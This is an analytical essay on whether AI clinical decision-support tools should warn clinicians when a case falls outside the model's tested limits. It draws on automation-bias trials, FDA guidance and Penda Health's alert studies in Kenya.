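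The researchers counted only explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to see a doctor did not count, so a cautious reply could still score as having no disclaimer. The 2022 figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The paper reports that the disclaimer rate for images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its figures for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four image models from 2025, included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Even if the other three models had included none, the average across the four would be about 10%. The researchers ran all their tests in early 2025, so neither set of figures describes current models.

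Sharma and colleagues want every medical output to carry a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. Earlier disclaimers matched risk poorly. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can also do serious harm.

It is also unclear how much protection disclaimers give. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which simple, persistent disclaimers could influence how people relied on a model. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail".

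### The argument for scope notices

The case for telling clinicians about a limit during use has four premises:

1. Clinicians can't learn a model's competence boundary from documents alone.
2. The system has information about the case that a document lacks.
3. A timely notice changes what clinicians decide.
4. The gain from better decisions outweighs the cost of the notices.

If all four hold, a system should display scope notices. The first two are fairly easy to defend for general-purpose models. The third has only indirect support, and the fourth depends on how often the notices are right and how much harm they could prevent.

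### What documents and training can teach

Providers' contracts mostly contain broad disclaimers, and a randomised trial suggests that filling the gap by training hospital staff would be difficult. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan took part after completing a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

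Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. The other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the first group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points.

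Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced clinicians. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

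Automation bias may be weaker in real consultations. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by physicians who didn't, and did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot. But if the chatbot's assessments were mostly right, physicians who copied them might write notes similar to those of physicians who reasoned independently.

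One could object to the first premise that these clinicians lacked a good document. Nobody had told the physicians in Pakistan which cases the advice got wrong, and they could not have learned this from a general course on AI. The objection works well for a device with a few stable limits, since a clinician can easily remember, for example, that the UpDoc insulin app is not for type 1 diabetes. But a general-purpose model has many more limits, some of them unknown, and they can change with each update, so even a diligent clinician couldn't keep them all in mind.

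### What FDA asks software to show

Unlike a manual, which is the same for every patient, software can check each patient's age and whether the record contains their blood results. In its January 2026 guidance on decision support, FDA recommends showing clinicians which inputs are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives two examples. In one, software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease and indicates whether the record is missing any expected information. In the other, software uses a lung patient's daily step count to suggest follow-up. It flags days without data and large day-to-day variations, either of which could affect the suggestion.

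An age of 34 could count as an "unexpected" value in a tool for people over 50, although FDA doesn't give such an example. The labelling can identify the intended patients, so a company could also follow the guidance by stating the age limit in the manual and showing no warning when a GP enters a 34-year-old patient's details.

FDA wants software to avoid information overload by presenting the information most important to the decision first and making further detail available. It also says some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the resulting presentation.

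The second premise is true, but only for limits that someone has recorded and facts that someone has entered.

### Graded alerts in Nairobi

The best evidence on whether clinicians respond to messages from a language model comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a report by Penda and OpenAI, describes AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. Its alerts are about the clinician's work rather than the model's limits, but a scope notice would also have to get a busy clinician to read it and respond.

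In the first version, clinicians clicked a button when they wanted feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits, and often didn't act on feedback that was correct. Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background and show one of three colours. The table also gives the share of visits in which independent physicians later found an error, according to the last colour the model had assigned:

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician saw | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
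|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician could ignore | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The timing of the check mattered a good deal. Penda first tried running it when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The final version ran whenever the clinician finished a field such as the diagnosis. In testing, acknowledging one red alert started a check of the next, half-written field and produced another alert, so engineers removed that trigger. Later, replies became too slow when many clinicians used the tool at once, and Penda rewrote the code to bring the average below three seconds.

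Penda kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature, but relaxed the rule for incomplete histories because the model's standard required more detail than the clinics could realistically record.

In early 2025, Penda randomly assigned about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to see the alerts. For the others, Penda logged the alerts without showing them. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which group a visit belonged to. In the main period, clinicians with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

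During the first month, the reductions were only about 6% and 4%, and could have been due to chance. Clinicians had received training at the start, but 35% to 40% of their visits still ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues at each clinic coach the others, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and showed clinicians how their own rate compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. Penda had also fixed problems with the alerts' speed and reliability at around the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the coaching and the repairs.

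The physicians who rated the visits agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected those physicians and took part in the analysis. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ clearly between the groups.

### The follow-up trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested AI Consult again, at 16 Penda clinics with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. This time there were no extra incentives to follow the alerts. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for the clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't establish a benefit to patients,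 although a small one remains possible.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' choice unjustified 71.6% of the time. So even good advice in a pop-up that clinicians have to acknowledge may have only a partial effect.

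Individual alerts can still matter a great deal. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent a child home with a condition that a specialist later confirmed. In the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another assessment. The tool did not yet display red alerts reliably, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen these alerts.

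Neither study can settle whether a notice about the model's limits would work. Researchers could test one with the design used in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026). At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a care plan, saw a model's feedback and could then revise the plan. Physicians who had examined the same patients compared the two versions without knowing which was which. A trial of scope notices could add the notice to the feedback and measure how often it improved a plan or made a good one worse.

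### Warnings can put doctors off good advice

A useful notice would make clinicians more sceptical of wrong answers without making them reject right ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests how hard this is. Physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a model's help, giving 736 pairs of answers. They also judged whether the sources that the model cited supported its advice:

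| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong, model was right: physician switched | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right, model was wrong: physician held firm | 92% | 35% |

Physicians seem to have treated a missing source as a warning. They almost always resisted bad advice without one, but they also rejected most of the good advice. The physicians decided which sources counted as support, and the cases with and without support may have differed in other ways, so the missing source may not fully explain the difference in how they responded. If a scope notice had a similar effect, it would help most where the model is usually wrong. It could do more harm than good for a group of patients the model handles well but has never been tested on.

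Explaining a model's output does not reliably prevent it from misleading clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy even when visual explanations were provided. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. An out-of-scope notice should therefore make checking easier. For example, a GP assessing a younger adult with memory loss could do more with a link to the possible causes in that age group than with a paragraph about how the model produced its ranking.

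### Alert fatigue and over-refusal

People who see too many poor alerts stop reading them, so Penda put a lot of effort into its thresholds. Some false alarms were still hard to avoid. One clinician complained of a red alert for prescribing an injection, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

Scope notices could easily have a worse record, since only 30% of flags were right in the earlier example of 1,000 cases. At that rate, a clinician would read about 2.3 wrong notices for every right one, so the notices would be worthwhile only if a right one did at least 2.3 times as much good as a wrong one did harm. If clinicians acted on only half of the right notices but still spent time on all the wrong ones, the ratio would have to be about 4.7. A notice that might prevent a missed encephalitis could easily meet that standard, but one about an unusual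 date format in the record probably couldn't.

In the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it. In the 2026 trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time isn't inevitable.

Grading the notices by importance is the obvious response to fatigue. The assistant could interrupt the GP when it hasn't been tested on the patient's age group and a missed diagnosis would be dangerous, and put notices about less important gaps behind an icon. Someone would have to decide which gaps are dangerous, and Penda's experience suggests that getting this right would take several attempts with real users.

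Instead of showing a notice, a company could make the assistant refuse. The GP would then lose a list of diagnoses that might have been good enough, perhaps one with encephalitis near the top. Showing the answer with a notice keeps that benefit, but if the answer is wrong, the GP may find it hard to disregard. In some of the research that *PaperTrail* reviews, withholding direct answers reduced overreliance, but it often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their judgment of when to rely on a model.

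### Silence read as approval

Clinicians who are used to scope notices may take the absence of one to mean that the case is safe. FDA's account of automation bias covers this danger under errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. It distinguishes these from errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice.

Penda's figures show that an all-clear can be misleading. Physicians found a treatment error in about a third of visits for which the model's last colour on treatment was green. For the choice of tests, errors were about as common in red visits (29.4%) as in green ones (30.7%). Penda had wanted to display nothing when the model found no concern, but it added the green tick because clinicians kept waiting for a possible alert. In three safety reports from the group with alerts, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course, including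 for a patient in early pregnancy who received a drug unsuitable for her.

Software can reduce this risk by displaying what it checked, for instance "Age and pregnancy status are within the tested range. Nobody has tested this tool on rare causes of memory loss." This is less misleading than a tick. But it adds a line to read for every patient, and clinicians soon give a sentence that always appears as little attention as they give a disclaimer.

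### False precision about the model's limits

A message such as "This case is 83% within my competence" would look more informative than it is. Models' stated confidence has been a poor guide to whether they are right, and *When Confidence Fails* notes that it may not even match the probabilities the model computes internally. A model that misdiagnoses a patient may also misjudge its ability to handle the case.

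This objection is strong against notices that a model composes from its own estimate, but weak against notices that report a fact. "We tested this tool on 500 patients, none of them under 50" is not a prediction of how well the model would do on a 34-year-old. The company can take the numbers from its test records, and the software can insert them without using the model. The remaining risk is that a clinician reads "not tested" as "bad". The table of physicians' responses to missing sources suggests this is quite likely.

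### Who carries the blame

A company can easily display a notice, but a clinician who overrides it may face legal or professional consequences. If the GP continues with the ranking and the patient comes to harm, the log will include the warning. Penda shared clinicians' rates of unresolved red alerts with them to encourage improvement, but a court or employer could use the same kind of record against them. In the 2026 trial, clinicians departed at least partly from the advice in 80.5% of the red-alert cases, so such a record could damage even a fairly typical clinician.

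Companies therefore have a reason to issue too many notices, much as they have a reason to write broad disclaimers into contracts. Clinicians may accept this more readily than they should. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most German GP trainees said that responsibility for decisions stayed with the physician, but three recalled cases in which a model's output had risked strongly influencing them. Some participants also thought that doctors without colleagues nearby would find the models more useful and be more likely to accept suggestions without enough checking.

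But a specific notice also creates evidence against the company. If the assistant displays "not tested under 50" hundreds of times a month, the company can hardly argue that it didn't foresee use on younger patients. Hospitals could ask for these counts in their contracts and require the company to test the assistant on the untested cases that come up most often. Without such a requirement, the company could put off testing indefinitely and leave clinicians to deal with the problem one patient at a time.

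### Blocking the case or leaving it to the hospital

Critics of scope notices can argue that a company that can detect an out-of-scope case should block it instead of warning the clinician. European device law supports this view, since it ranks safe design above warnings. A block also works even if a tired clinician doesn't read the message. IDx-DR, the retinal screening system, gives no result for photographs it can't use, which is better than giving a guess with a caveat.

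Blocking is the better choice when an answer would be worthless or very dangerous and clinicians would rarely have a good reason to proceed. The woman with memory loss is a harder case. The ranking is untested at her age but not necessarily wrong, and a GP with no neurologist nearby might reasonably want to see it. If the assistant withholds it, the GP can paste the same history into a general chatbot with no age limit and no notice. If the assistant shows it with a notice, the GP stays with a product whose maker at least recorded what it had tested.

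Another option is to let the hospital set the limits. It knows its patients and specialists, can test the model on its own records, and can decide that a use is acceptable in the memory clinic but not in the emergency department. Duke has done some of this with its record-search tool. But the hospital still has to tell clinicians about the limits, and a policy on the intranet has the same weakness as a manual. If the hospital sets an age limit, it could have the software display a scope notice with the name of a person to call. A GP in a small practice has no committee to set limits, so any notice would have to come from the company that built the tool.
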